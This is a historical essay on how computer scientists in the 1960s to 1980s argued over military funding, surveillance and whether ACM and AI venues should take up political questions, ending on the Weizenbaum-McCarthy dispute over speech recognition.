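# Social Consequences in Technical Venues: Computing's Disputes of the 1980s and the Later Fight over AI Safety

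## Computing in the early 1980s: its associations, its networks and its military sponsor

Computer scientists in the United States have argued since the late 1960s about how responsible they are for the uses of their work, and where they should debate the question. In the 1970s and 1980s, they disagreed over government surveillance, software for defence against nuclear missiles, and military funding for much of their research. Some wanted their associations, conferences, journals and mailing lists to discuss these issues. Others replied that these venues were for technical work, not politics. A similar dispute arose in the 2020s, when artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagreed over whether AI safety is a technical subject.

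A *technical venue* here means a conference, journal, association or moderated mailing list whose stated purpose is technical work. Venues differed in who could decide what appeared there.

### The associations and their conferences

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), founded in 1947, was the main American society of computer scientists. Its members elected a president and a council, which spoke for the association. Special interest groups, each devoted to one subject such as graphics or programming languages, ran most of the conferences. Journal editors chose what to publish on the advice of referees, and volunteer committees chose the conference papers. One editor could therefore decide to publish an opinion piece, but a public statement in ACM's name needed the council's approval.

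AI researchers had two bodies of their own. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) had met every second year since 1969 under a small board of trustees. The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) began in 1979, with members and elected officers, and held its own conference in most years from 1980. For both conferences, a programme chair recruited reviewers for the papers, and the organisers chose the panels and the invited speakers themselves.

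AI was a small field. At the end of 1984 the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984) counted fewer than ten first-rank university programmes in machine intelligence. AAAI's first three presidents, Allen Newell, Edward Feigenbaum and Marvin Minsky, came from Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and MIT. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, had built up its main academic centres of AI at the same three universities, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999).

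### The ARPANET and its digests

Between conferences, researchers wrote to each other over the ARPANET, a computer network DARPA started in 1969. According to the *ARPANET Information Brochure* (Dennett, Feinler and Perillo, 1985), DARPA paid the operating costs, set policy and approved subscribers, while the Defense Communications Agency ran the equipment. In 1983 the Defense Department moved its operational traffic to a separate network, MILNET, and kept the ARPANET for research. The general public had no access. Users had to be doing government business or research, or running the government's own equipment, and they could use the network only for the official business that had justified their access. Volunteer host administrators at each site enforced the rules and could cut a user off. If a site left a violation uncorrected, the Defense Communications Agency could disconnect the whole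 machine.

Daily practice was looser. Stacy (1982), in *Getting Started Computing at the AI Lab*, a guide for newcomers at MIT, said that friendly personal messages did no harm and that the network could not have developed without that sort of freedom. Stacy warned that mail for "commercial profit or political purposes" was "both anti-social and illegal" and could get MIT into trouble with the government. The 1985 brochure forbade commerce and private gain but did not mention politics, so the ban on political mail that Stacy described may have rested on the official-business rule or on local custom. Neither text settled whether two DARPA-funded researchers could use the network to discuss whether a DARPA weapon would work.

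Much of the discussion ran through mailing lists, single addresses that forwarded a message to every subscriber. Some had several thousand recipients by 1982. On the busier lists, a moderator selected messages and sent them out in numbered issues called digests. Ken Laws of SRI International, a contract research institute in California, moderated AIList, the digest on AI, from April 1983 to December 1987. The archive, *Artificial Intelligence List (AIList) Digest*, holds about 8,000 items, or some 140 a month. Peter Neumann, also at SRI, started the RISKS Forum in 1985 to cover dangers from computer systems, and a third digest, ARMS-D, dealt with arms control. A moderator did not need approval from referees or a council. He could also tell a writer to try another list, which was little trouble for the writer.

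### The Defense Department's money

According to the National Research Council, the Defense Department supplied about 60 per cent of federal research money for computer science between 1976 and 1995. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian sponsor, supplied about 20 per cent. Federal money made up roughly 70 per cent of university research funds in computer science and electrical engineering from 1976 on, according to the National Academies.

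The military's share of research funding grew further in the early 1980s, though estimates of how much differ. Clark Thompson, a Berkeley computer scientist who attacked military control of research in the magazine *Computers and People* in 1986, calculated that the civilian NSF's share of funding for basic research in academic computer science fell from 69 per cent in 1976 to about 31 per cent in 1985. The National Research Council put NSF's share of funding for all basic research in the field at 40 to 45 per cent, except between 1983 and 1987, and found its share of university research steady at about 40 per cent. Thompson counted only basic research at universities and was arguing for a change of policy, so the steep fall he reported deserves some caution. Both accounts show NSF's share of basic research funding at a low point in the middle of the decade.

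*Does DOD Funding Skew Computer Science Research?*, published in The Scientist, reported the preliminary findings of a committee of ACM's special interest group on the theory of computation. Support for computer science research from the four main federal agencies had grown almost tenfold since 1976, to an estimated $500 million or more, and the committee saw serious questions about the influence that came with the Defense Department's share.

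The military share was much higher in AI. The table sums the National Research Council's figures for basic and applied research, in millions of dollars. Strategic Computing was a DARPA programme that began in 1983.

| Year | All federal AI research | Strategic Computing's part | DARPA's part, all programmes | Defense Department's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 106 | 49 | 78 | 84% |
| 1985 | 157 | 63 | 112 | 84% |
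| 1986 | 252 | 116 | 179 | 86% |
| 1987 | 257 | 92 | 180 | 86% |
| 1988 | 274 | 115 | 187 | 84% |

Basic research depended less on the military, and the Defense Department's share of its funding fell from 73 per cent in 1984 to 59 per cent in 1988. But most of the growth came in applied work, where the military share never dropped below 91 per cent.

Congress had also restricted the research the department could fund. In 1969, during the Vietnam War, it passed the Mansfield Amendment, section 203 of the defence procurement act for fiscal year 1970, which barred the department from funding any research project without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Histories of AI often describe a sharp change at this point, and the National Research Council writes of a swift decline in some of the military's support for basic research.

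Senator Mike Mansfield asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, to check how the department applied his amendment. This first audit, GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act* (June 1970), found a milder effect. The armed services had disqualified 434 of about 6,600 projects. These accounted for $8.8 million of that year's money, about 2 per cent, although the loss over later years would have been larger because most projects ran for a long time. The Navy dropped a fourteen-year study of tooth decay, arguing that most sailors did not stay in the service long enough. DARPA, then called ARPA, read the law broadly and disqualified nothing, not even a $9.6 million project on computer methods for behavioural science that the auditors thought questionable.

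Congress loosened the amendment's wording a year later. The amendment affected AI mainly by changing how people had to justify research. The Deputy Secretary of Defense ordered a written statement of military purpose for every project, even in pure research. DARPA's managers had to defend AI by its use to the armed forces, and in the 1970s they moved from open-ended support of a few laboratories towards directed projects that were expected to produce results. A researcher who thought of his work as basic science might therefore have a military justification on file for it. Thompson believed that dependence on military funding also kept computer scientists quiet, since anyone who attacked a large military programme was attacking the budget of his own field.

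### Strategic Computing and the Strategic Defense Initiative

DARPA published *Strategic Computing*, its plan for the Strategic Computing Initiative, on 28 October 1983. The plan requested $50 million for fiscal year 1984, $95 million for 1985 and $150 million for 1986, and projected spending of about $600 million over five years; the National Research Council puts the commitment over the planned ten years at $1 billion. The goal was to produce machines that could see, understand speech and reason like human experts. Three military projects were to "pull" the research along: a self-driving vehicle for the Army; a "pilot's associate" to help Air Force pilots who had too much information and too little time; and a battle management system for the Navy's aircraft carrier groups. Battle management software tracks threats, assigns weapons and coordinates a fight, often without time for human decisions.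 Industry would build the applications, and universities would do much of the underlying research.

DARPA used a radar failure to justify the programme. It said that attackers in a recent conflict had learned to fly towards a computer-controlled radar in groups of four and then split in four directions. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it lost all four aircraft, and correcting its software took several days. DARPA concluded that the forces needed computers that could adapt to surprise. A year later the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, endorsed the three projects, but its task force described a large gap between existing systems and those the military would need. It compared a laboratory demonstration that used 100 rules of expert knowledge and had a day to answer with a life-or-death system that would need 10,000 rules and have to answer in one second.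 Task force members could not agree on how soon such systems would arrive.

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", was a separate programme under its own office in the Defense Department. President Ronald Reagan announced it on 23 March 1983 as a long-term research effort to remove the threat of nuclear missiles by detecting a Soviet attack and intercepting the missiles in flight. Finn and DuPont (2020), in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*, put its cost at $22 billion over eight years and cite estimates from the time of $400 billion to $800 billion for the whole project. SDI would have depended on battle management more than any other system of the period. DARPA had already used missile defence as its extreme example, a system that would have to react so fast that it would need "almost complete reliance" on automation, while the decisions would be complex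 and hard to predict.

### Boundary-work, and what a venue can do with a concern

In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) used the term "boundary-work" for arguments over what belongs inside a science, in which scientists pick out certain characteristics of science, such as its methods or values, to exclude some other activity. Gieryn asked what scientists gained by drawing the line between science and non-science in one place or another, whereas philosophers had long looked for the correct place to draw it.

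Gieryn's first example was John Tyndall, a Victorian physicist who lectured to the public in London and wanted more money and authority for science. Tyndall described science as practical and bound to observable fact when he argued against the clergy. When he argued against engineers, who could claim the steam engine and the telegraph, he described it as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake, like reading Homer. Gieryn did not accuse him of bad faith, since science has both sides and Tyndall emphasized the one that suited his opponent.

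The anatomists of early nineteenth-century Edinburgh used the same method to expel a rival. George Combe and other phrenologists claimed to read a person's character from the shape of the skull. The anatomists replied that phrenology served religious and political ends, that its theories were too vague to test, and that its followers appealed to the public instead of to experts. Combe lost his bid for a university chair, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science did not let him form a phrenological section. Physiologists still adopted some phrenological ideas, but they did not accept the phrenologists as colleagues.

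Gieryn's third case was close to computing. In August 1982 the Defense Department blocked about 150 of 626 papers at a conference of optical engineers in San Diego, because the work, though unclassified, might have had military uses and scientists from the Soviet bloc attended the meetings. The next month, a National Academy of Sciences panel argued that university research should stay free of such controls because it was "basic" and leaked little of military value. The panel also argued that this research deserved more money because it was essential to military and industrial progress. Computer scientists faced similar controls. Thompson reported that the presidents of twelve technical societies had written to the Secretary of Defense about the department's powers over conferences and papers, and found it "humiliating" that ACM had not signed.

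Gieryn concluded that scientists draw boundaries to extend their authority, to shut out rivals, or to protect their independence, which often includes freedom from blame for what others do with their results. He expected specialties within a science to argue in the same way, and most of the computing disputes were between specialties. Describing a dispute this way does not settle who is right. A moderator who turns away a message on nuclear policy may be protecting his sponsors, or he may just be trying to keep an AI digest readable.

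Such a moderator, like an editor or a programme committee, has three main choices. He can admit the concern as it stands. He can ask for it in another form, for instance as a claim about what programs can do, with the politics left out. Or he can send it elsewhere, to a list on arms control or a public meeting. Sending it elsewhere is a mild response if the other place exists and reaches the same people; otherwise it comes close to a refusal. He can also label what he admits, as ACM's own magazine did when it printed Thompson's case against military funding, *Military direction of academic CS research*, as an opinion under the heading "Viewpoint".

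### Two kinds of objection

Suppose the Army wants a vehicle that drives itself and fires on enemy tanks. One critic says it will mistake tractors for tanks. This is a *reliability objection*, the claim that a system cannot be trusted to work as intended. Another critic says no machine should choose whom to kill. This is a *purpose objection*, the claim that a system should not be built or funded, even if it works. Better cameras and more testing might satisfy the first critic but would not satisfy the second, who may think an accurate vehicle is worse than an inaccurate one.

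Finn and DuPont describe discussions in 1982 within Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), which began as a mailing list at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory. Lucy Suchman, one of its early leaders, asked whether members should oppose military computing because it was wrong or because it was not feasible. The answer affected where they could make their case. Referees can check a claim that a program will fail against specifications, tests and the record of similar systems, but they have no comparable procedure for a claim that a working weapon should not exist. The same person often raised both objections, though, and a critic who mainly objected to a system's purpose had a reason to talk about its reliability.

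## The Association for Computing Machinery and political questions, 1968 to 1985

ACM had dealt with a purpose objection to military computing ten years before its members were divided over Vietnam. Edmund Berkeley, an actuary who had worked on the Navy's computers at Harvard during the Second World War, helped to found the association and later edited a monthly magazine, *Computers and Automation*. In *On the Procrustean Bed*, Longo (2013) used Berkeley's papers to reconstruct what happened when he brought the matter to ACM. In 1958 Berkeley asked his readers what responsibility scientists had for the weapons they helped to produce. About half of the many who replied thought it was not their concern. Berkeley answered with a parable about a locksmith who lets a stranger blindfold him and lead him to a safe, opens it for good pay, and learns from the newspaper that it held a device for directing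 weapons against any town in the world. Berkeley argued that a locksmith had a legal duty to check that his customer had a right to the safe, and that a computer scientist had the same duty to check on whoever hired him.

In June 1958 Berkeley asked ACM for a committee on the subject, pointing out that atomic scientists had already accepted a special responsibility of this kind. By September the committee had four members: Berkeley, Saul Gorn of the University of Pennsylvania as chairman, Arvid Jacobson of Wayne State University and Mel Shader of IBM. Gorn warned the others that much of ACM's membership did government work and that questions of patriotism would come up. He thought that "the Association has a purely scientific function" and should find out what computers could do, whether others used them for good or ill. Jacobson thought ACM should discuss the uses of computers, but he wanted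 to keep loyalty to one's country out of any resolution because the subject was controversial. He also regarded ACM as an American body first, while Berkeley reminded the committee that ACM had members in Canada and England. Berkeley could answer the argument that people would make weapons with or without computers by pointing out that intercontinental missiles needed guidance devices that computer scientists helped to design.

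The committee finished its report in November. Its members had agreed that recommending an official position for ACM was not part of their task. They wrote that a computer scientist could not rightly ignore his social responsibilities or pass them to someone else. They named some desirable work, such as cancer research and traffic planning, and took their example of undesirable work from W. J. Pickering, head of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. Pickering had foreseen a radar set, a telephone circuit and a computer deciding to destroy an enemy nation, too fast for any human observer to check the calculations. The passage fits the automatic decision to launch, a narrower target than missile guidance, which Longo reads it as condemning. Pickering raised both of the two kinds of objection, since he worried that nobody could catch an error and that no human would be deciding.

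The committee asked the ACM Council to publish the report without committing the association to it, to encourage discussion in journals and at meetings, and to let the committee continue. In December the Council postponed its decision, saying it had not had time to study the report. In March 1959 it accepted the report and kept the committee "on a stand-by basis".

### Protest at the conferences, 1969 to 1972

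Computer People for Peace was a group of antiwar programmers in New York. Historians disagree over whether it started in 1968 or 1969, according to The Outline's *Remembering the ’70s activist group that tried to save us*, and one puts its membership at about 200. It was first called Computer Professionals for Peace, but in October 1970 the members replaced "Professionals" because they felt the word limited the group and "smacked of elitism", according to *Computer People for Peace*, a blog post about the group's newsletter, *Interrupt*. By then or soon afterwards, it had contacts in cities from Boston to Los Angeles, and in Poughkeepsie, where IBM had a large plant.

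In 1969 the group petitioned ACM to adopt its views as national policy. *Mainframe, Interrupted* (Kagan 2019), an interview with the programmer Joan Greenbaum, reproduces the wording. The petitioners opposed the war in Vietnam, the American military presence around the world, the "economic and political subversion of other nations", discrimination in the computer field, and mass data banks that threatened privacy. Collective Action in Tech, an online archive of protests by technology workers, dates the campaign to March 1969 and records that New York members collected 320 signatures on petitions against the military's use of technology.

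Computer people plainly knew something about data banks and discrimination in computing jobs, but the demand about the war contained no claim about computers. Greenbaum, who sat on the group's steering committee, told Kagan that people at ACM conventions were "just dumbfounded" by the antiwar literature, though others came up quietly to say they agreed and joined the mailing list.

The protesters also targeted employers. In May 1970 they took leaflets and black balloons marked "Honeywell Kills" to a Joint Computer Conference in Atlantic City, a combined trade show and technical meeting with an estimated 25,000 visitors. They chose Honeywell because war work made up 34 per cent of its sales, according to Greenbaum's essay for the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. Police escorted them off the main floor. ACM had a financial stake in these conferences. In *Peter J. Denning,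 ACM President 1980* (Denning 2022), the former president recalls that AFIPS, the federation of computing societies behind the conferences, paid ACM a substantial sum each year for supporting them, and that ACM ran short in lean years. Denning does not connect this money with ACM's caution about politics, but it gave ACM some reason not to quarrel with the exhibitors.

ACM was more accommodating when the protesters asked for discussion. Under pressure from computer workers, the organisers of its September 1970 conference, ACM 70, included panels on the social implications of computing. The panels did not commit the association to a position, and Berkeley's committee had relied on the same distinction between discussing an issue and taking a side in 1958. Scientists and Engineers for Social and Political Action, a group started by physicists, joined the protesters at the conference and called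 on people to pledge not to work for firms with military contracts.

At another ACM conference, members of Computer People for Peace collected $470 from participants toward bail for Clark Squire, a programmer jailed with other Black Panthers on conspiracy charges. They also got ACM to promise to investigate the case. Greenbaum told Kagan that the collection did not change many minds. The judge kept Squire in jail until a jury acquitted all the defendants in 1971.

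The group did use its members' technical knowledge on privacy. In a 1971 booklet on data banks, it asked Congress to acknowledge that no technical safeguards could protect personal data, and to limit what governments and companies collected and exchanged. A year later, its members told Congress that they would not let the public believe they could design data banks safe enough to trust. These arguments to Congress were about reliability, although the group's main complaint was about the purposes computers served. By 1974 the group had broken up, and it offered its mailing list to Science for the People, a radical scientists' organisation.

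A separate group inside ACM objected to the association's choice of Chicago for its 1971 conference. Many on the left had associated the city with repression since the police violence at the 1968 Democratic convention. The objectors scheduled a counter-conference for the same days, 3 to 5 August 1971, at a motel in Boulder, Colorado, and promised sessions of high technical quality. Most of them were ACM members, many in responsible positions, and they had no plans for a rival society. Their statement of purpose defined a professional partly by his technical standards, but first by his acceptance of responsibility for the consequences of his work, "including indirect and remote consequences". They argued that if they merely stayed at home while ACM met in Chicago, they would share responsibility for the decision.

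Physicists had just had the same dispute. By February 1969, 706 members of the American Physical Society (APS), about 2.5 per cent, had signed letters or petitions to move its 1970 meeting out of Chicago, Physics Today reported. The society's officers replied that it was late to move such a large meeting, that they might have to pay heavy penalties to the hotel, that they risked blacklisting, and that moving would be a political act. Because the first three reasons were practical, it is hard to judge how much the political one mattered. The officers polled the members and kept the meeting in Chicago. Members had also voted down an amendment because they thought the society should not take public stands on social issues, according to APS. The officers treated staying in Chicago as neutral, while the organisers in Boulder denied that ACM had a neutral option.

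In August 1972, Berkeley spoke as a founder at ACM's 25th anniversary dinner in Boston. The conference organisers had invited him although some members had urged them to keep him off the programme. In a speech of less than seven minutes, he said that anyone furthering military uses of computers should quit, and criticised Honeywell for designing antipersonnel bombs. He called it a "gross neglect of responsibility" that ACM had no committees to investigate whether applications of computers were good or evil. Grace Hopper, a pioneer of programming languages who had worked with him at Harvard during the Second World War, led several prominent members out of the room.

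*Computerworld*, a trade newspaper, put the speech on its front page. Longo quotes the evening's toastmaster, Eric Weiss, as recalling that ACM never publicly referred to it. Berkeley's complaint about committees reflected experience, since he had been secretary of the one that the Council left on stand-by thirteen years earlier. The walk-out also bore out Gorn's 1958 warning. Many people in the room worked for the firms and agencies that Berkeley was condemning, and an official ACM position against military computing would have condemned them as well.

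### Guidelines, elections and the rule of expertise

Jean Sammet, ACM's president in the mid-1970s, tried to deal with the problem by setting rules. In May 1975 she devoted her president's letter in *Communications of the ACM* to "guidelines for deeply political/social issues". Most of her letters that year were about ordinary business, such as refereeing and publications, and three dealt with the diversity of ACM's members. By writing guidelines, she treated deeply political and social issues as a separate category that needed its own procedure.

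Denning remembers Sammet as the leader of a camp that wanted ACM to be "strictly scientific within its charter". An argument from the charter differs from one about expertise, because computer scientists could know a great deal about how the armed forces used their machines even if their association's charter gave it no authority to speak on the subject. The charter argument also lets an officer avoid saying whether the protesters are right. But it cannot settle what the association's rules should be, since members can change them.

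The opposing camp followed Herb Grosch, who wanted ACM to be politically active on human rights. The issue had widened by then. Toland's *SIGCAS in the early days* (2016), an excerpt from her chapter in *Communities of Computing*, describes debates within ACM during the 1960s and 1970s over the Vietnam War, the women's movement and the human rights of Soviet computer scientists. The Soviet scientists' situation was arguably closer to ACM's own business than the war, because they were colleagues. Toland describes SIGCAS, ACM's special interest group on computers and society, as a leading participant in these debates.

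Members of a special interest group could discuss political questions within ACM without speaking for the whole association. The groups gained considerable independence in 1973, two years after the Council, short of money, seized their accumulated funds. Denning led the rewriting of the bylaw that protected them. The change had nothing to do with politics, but it gave groups with unpopular interests more control over their own affairs.

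The fight continued after the guidelines. In 1976 ACM's nominating committee chose Denning and Carl Hammer as candidates for president and passed over Grosch, who got onto the ballot by petition. Sammet and others pressed Denning to withdraw so that Hammer could win. Denning refused, with Hammer's support, because he thought withdrawing would set a bad precedent. He and Hammer split the votes of members who disliked Grosch, and Grosch won with less than a majority. His victory is therefore weak evidence of how many members wanted a more political ACM. Some in the association evidently wanted to find out, because in 1978 and 1979 it had a Committee on Member Attitudes to Non-Technical Activities, listed in Tracy and Misa's (2009) guide to archives.

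Denning became president in 1980 and looked for a position between the camps. He argued that ACM should take part in public policy only when its expertise gave it something valuable to offer. Under him the association produced white papers on the loss of university computer scientists to industry, on standards for experimental computer science, on a proposed network for computer science departments, and on cryptography. The first three served the field's own interests. In the fourth, ACM opposed proposals for the government to review cryptography research before publication, which officials defended on national security grounds. Denning's rule therefore allowed ACM to take part in disputes in which the Defense Department had a stake, provided its members could contribute as computer scientists.

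Like refereeing, Denning's rule favoured objections about reliability, because it gave computer scientists no special standing on whether a country should own missiles. Berkeley would have rejected that limit. In 1958 he had argued that technical knowledge created a special duty to speak about the social uses of science, since the people who build a system are often the first to see what it could be used for. Denning's rule let ACM use its members' knowledge without taking on that duty. The Council still had to judge which questions called for expertise, and it was quarrelsome during Denning's term. Twice, one member tried to have another censured.

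### The 1984 statement on reliability

By the early 1980s, fear of computer failures had given ACM's leaders a new reason to speak in public. Banks, hospitals, schools and government offices now depended on computers, so the danger concerned many people who had never thought about military contracts. In 1981 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an association of mostly rich countries, each published a study of society's vulnerability to computer failures. *The Boundaries of Responsibility* (Kennedy 2025) traces how computer scientists responded, from these worries to a public statement in 1984.

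The ACM Council adopted its resolution on 8 October 1984 (Neumann, 1986, *RISKS-1.46*). Adele Goldberg, then ACM's president, described the discussions behind it at length in the February 1985 issue of *Communications of the ACM*. She was concerned about an "increasingly critical dependence on the use of computers", a phrase from her letter quoted in *Complex Systems Break in Complex Ways* (2015), an anniversary post on MetaFilter. In *Reflections on Computer-Related Risks*, Neumann (2008) recalls considerable debate among Council members in those years about how far ACM should represent real-world concerns over the use of computers.

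Kennedy finds two aims behind the 1984 statement. Computer scientists wanted to shore up public confidence in the reliability of computer systems and to establish a professional ethos that took account of the people their systems affected. The second aim partly answered the critics of the 1960s and 1970s, because it accepted that programmers have some responsibility to the public as well as to their employers. But those critics had wanted ACM to speak out against military use of computers and research paid for by the Defense Department. Kennedy concludes that the statement rejected these calls in favour of a narrower account of harm and responsibility. Under that account, computer scientists had a duty to do reliable work but no duty to ask whom it served, the question raised by Berkeley's parable of the locksmith.

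Neumann judged the outcome more warmly, and thought that ACM had shown "a genuine recognition of the importance of the social implications of our technologies". The two judgements are compatible, because Neumann was comparing ACM with an association that confined itself to technical papers, while Kennedy was comparing the statement with what the antiwar members had demanded. Kennedy's comparison is more useful for understanding what happened to the purpose objection. ACM took up the argument about harm from failure and left out the argument about harm from intended use.

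There are at least two explanations for that choice, and the record is not enough to decide between them. One is that reliability was what computer scientists knew about, as Denning's rule implied. The other is that it was the only social question a divided association could agree on, since a contractor and a pacifist can both want a warning system to work. A position against military funding would have divided the members, as Berkeley's speech had divided the guests at the dinner in Boston, and threatened the main source of money for their research. Neither explanation requires bad faith, and both may be true.

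ACM also faced a conflict between reassuring the public, which meant treating reliability as something professionals could achieve, and warning the public, which meant admitting how often they failed. Neumann had been collecting examples of such failures since 1976 in *Software Engineering Notes*, the newsletter of another ACM special interest group, though he later wondered whether he had been "preaching to the converted". The Council's resolution made the subject part of ACM's official business.

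Limiting the subject to reliability also excluded less than it seemed to, because military systems could fail like any others. Neumann opened the RISKS Forum under an ACM committee in August 1985. Its first issue began with the Council's resolution and included items on Strategic Computing and the software for SDI.

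## Surveillance: speech recognition in 1976 and the FBI's database in 1989

Computer People for Peace had told Congress that programmers could not make a data bank safe enough to trust. Joseph Weizenbaum, a professor of computer science at MIT, worried instead that if automatic speech recognition worked, governments would use it to listen in on people. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that AI researchers should leave some work undone, including speech recognition.

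Weizenbaum had himself written a famous AI program, ELIZA, between 1964 and 1966. It held typed conversations in the role of a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed that people responded to it as if it were a sympathetic companion. Edmund Berkeley, whose speech had caused the walk-out at ACM's dinner in 1972, reprinted the preface and introduction of Weizenbaum's book in his magazine, by then called *Computers and People* (1976). Berkeley thought some of the book's sweeping statements invited the question "How do you know?", but he urged his readers to find and read it.

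### Weizenbaum's argument

In his preface, Weizenbaum reduced the book to two claims, that people differ from machines and that there are "certain tasks which computers ought not be made to do", whether or not they can do them.

His second claim was that counselling and judging people should be left to humans, however clever machines became. He saw no limit to the intelligence a computer might attain, but he thought it would always be alien to some part of human life because a machine would learn from experiences unlike a person's. He also believed that treating someone as less than a whole person dehumanizes him. A machine that counselled or judged people would do this, he argued, because it would lack the understanding that humans gain by living as humans.

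In *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, Bruce Buchanan (1976), who worked on AI at Stanford, condensed Weizenbaum's argument into three propositions: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons; computers can never fully understand human problems; therefore it is wrong to make computers deal with human affairs. Buchanan thought the first premise was harder to apply than it looked. Elections, for example, treat voters as anonymous, and people want them to.

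The argument applies to psychotherapy but not to speech recognition, because a machine can transcribe telephone calls without understanding the callers' troubles. Against speech recognition, Weizenbaum relied on a separate rule, that researchers should renounce projects with "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". He claimed that the Defense Department, the chief sponsor of the research, saw it as a step toward a "fully automated battlefield", and that large organisations such as the government would use the machines for snooping once they existed.

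His evidence for the second claim was a New York Times report of August 1975 that the US National Security Agency was eavesdropping on virtually all the cable, telex and other non-telephone traffic leaving the country, and sorting it by computer. Weizenbaum inferred that the agency left out telephone calls only because computers could not yet recognize speech. This is plausible, since a telex message is already text that a computer can search. But it assumes that only technology held the agency back, and the passage he quoted did not establish that.

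### McCarthy's review and the answer to it

John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory and had given the field its name, titled his review "An Unreasonable Book". Weizenbaum (1976) replied in *A Response to John McCarthy*, which reached McCarthy over the ARPANET on 16 April. ACM's special interest group on AI, SIGART, printed the reply in issue 58 of its newsletter.

McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed partly about what Weizenbaum had written. McCarthy took him to be arguing that computers could not reason as powerfully as humans, and that researchers should give up on any problem they had not solved in twenty years. Weizenbaum quoted his book to rebut both readings, including a passage where he wrote that it would be wrong to make "impossibility arguments" from present ignorance. The quotations are a good answer to McCarthy. However, another reviewer, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg,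 also thought Weizenbaum expected machines never to match human imagination, so the book was probably easy to misread on this point.

They also disagreed over speech recognition. According to McCarthy, Weizenbaum had accused the Defense Department of funding the research in order to listen to telephone calls. Weizenbaum replied that he had described battlefield use as the sponsor's aim and snooping as his own forecast, which he still believed. That forecast does not depend on bad motives at DARPA, since a laboratory could develop the technology for pilots and another agency could then use it on telephone lines.

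The dispute was also about whether Weizenbaum was asking a scientific question. McCarthy listed as one of the main points of Weizenbaum's book that science is not the sole or even the main source of knowledge, and he challenged Weizenbaum to show him another source. Weizenbaum asked how McCarthy knew that his children were his own, and whether the ancients had any reliable knowledge before the Royal Society. These examples show that people know many things without scientific tests, but not that a researcher's moral conviction about speech recognition is knowledge, which Weizenbaum needed to show.

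McCarthy also found Weizenbaum's remark that people who know who they are "do not need to ask what they should do" menacing, because someone would have to apply it to particular cases, and he expected that to be a priesthood. Weizenbaum answered that he meant the opposite, that nobody needs an expert's guidance on moral questions. But he offered no way to settle disagreements between two researchers whose consciences give them different answers. Buchanan made the same criticism more gently, saying that since nobody knows what another person's conscience tells him, "we do not necessarily feel safer knowing it has been consulted".

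McCarthy and Weizenbaum's disagreement about psychotherapy was purely moral. They agreed that a task nobody should do is wrong for a computer too, and that psychotherapy was sometimes worth doing. McCarthy therefore saw no objection to a machine that cured patients, while Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders and asked what patients lost in the process. Applied to speech recognition, McCarthy's principle supports an objection to illegal wiretapping, whoever does it, but not to the research. The best reply is that wiretapping had stayed limited partly because people had to do the listening, and a machine would remove that limit.

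McCarthy went further and attributed the book to "new left" politics. He also warned outsiders that a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT lay behind it. Weizenbaum compared the first charge to calling someone a "pinko" and called the second indecent. The first charge was boundary-work, like the Edinburgh anatomists' attack on phrenology, and did not show that the forecast about telephone calls was wrong. Weizenbaum was political in one respect, though, as he wrote that he considered the Department of Defense "on the whole bad" and put quotation marks around "Defense".

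McCarthy kept a collection of comments on the book in a computer directory at Stanford, filed Weizenbaum's answer there, and asked to add Lederberg's review. He did not try to suppress the book. Weizenbaum had quoted an unnamed colleague's memorandum and said he had promised not to reveal the author, and McCarthy was checking up on this. Below the answer in McCarthy's file is a message to a man named Fredkin, asking whether Weizenbaum had obtained permission or had only announced that he would quote the author anonymously.

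### Two milder replies

Lederberg (1976), a Nobel laureate at Stanford, took the surveillance argument more seriously than McCarthy did. He wrote that speech machines "might make large scale wire-tapping irresistible" and perhaps end the telephone's usefulness for private conversation, but that they might also free millions of office workers from typing up other people's words. He did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in deciding which innovations were dangerous, and noted that people could still argue against Gutenberg or Faraday. He wanted society to be alert to both outcomes, but did not suggest who should act on the warning, or when.

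Lederberg also called the book's prophecy that machines would never emulate human imagination "beyond the range of scientific criticism", and thought it could discourage researchers with modest and achievable goals. He found it hard to discuss particular policies with an author who rejected, in human affairs, "instrumental reason", or reasoning about the best means to an end. This was a fair complaint about the book's general philosophy, but it did not apply to the warning about wiretapping, which Lederberg had just discussed by weighing one consequence against another.

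Buchanan objected mainly to Weizenbaum's refusal to give reasons. Weizenbaum had asked why anyone should have to explain a decision to stop dangerous research, such as work on recombinant DNA, which splices genes from different organisms. Buchanan answered that the public and its legislators could not make informed decisions if scientists would not explain themselves. He also thought the rule about unforeseeable side effects would prohibit almost any interesting research on energy, communication or transport.

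Weizenbaum had complained that programs were becoming so complex that managers and doctors no longer felt responsible for decisions made with them. Instead of a ban, Buchanan proposed research on programs that could show their line of reasoning, answer questions about their assumptions and convey their limits. This addressed the worry about unaccountable decisions well, but it did nothing about speech recognition, since police could still wiretap with a machine that explained its reasoning.

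The exchange appeared in many places. Lederberg's *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* carried a note that the New York Times Book Review had solicited and accepted it but, as far as he knew, never printed it. In September 1976 Lederberg remarked that the reviews had already been widely discussed over the computer networks. Buchanan planned to issue them as a Stanford memo and invited Weizenbaum to comment. Weizenbaum had no quarrel with Buchanan's review but asked him to include the answer to McCarthy, who did not want to change his own. The three reviews came out in November and are now among the *Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory technical reports* (1976). McCarthy's also reached hobbyists through Ahl's *The Best of Creative Computing Volume 2* (1977), and Sarasin (2022) lists notices in journals of sociology, mathematics and political science.

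AI researchers discussed the purpose objection at length, but none of the three reviewers accepted its conclusion that the research should stop. In 1983 DARPA made speech understanding by machines one of the goals of its Strategic Computing program.

### CPSR and the FBI's plan

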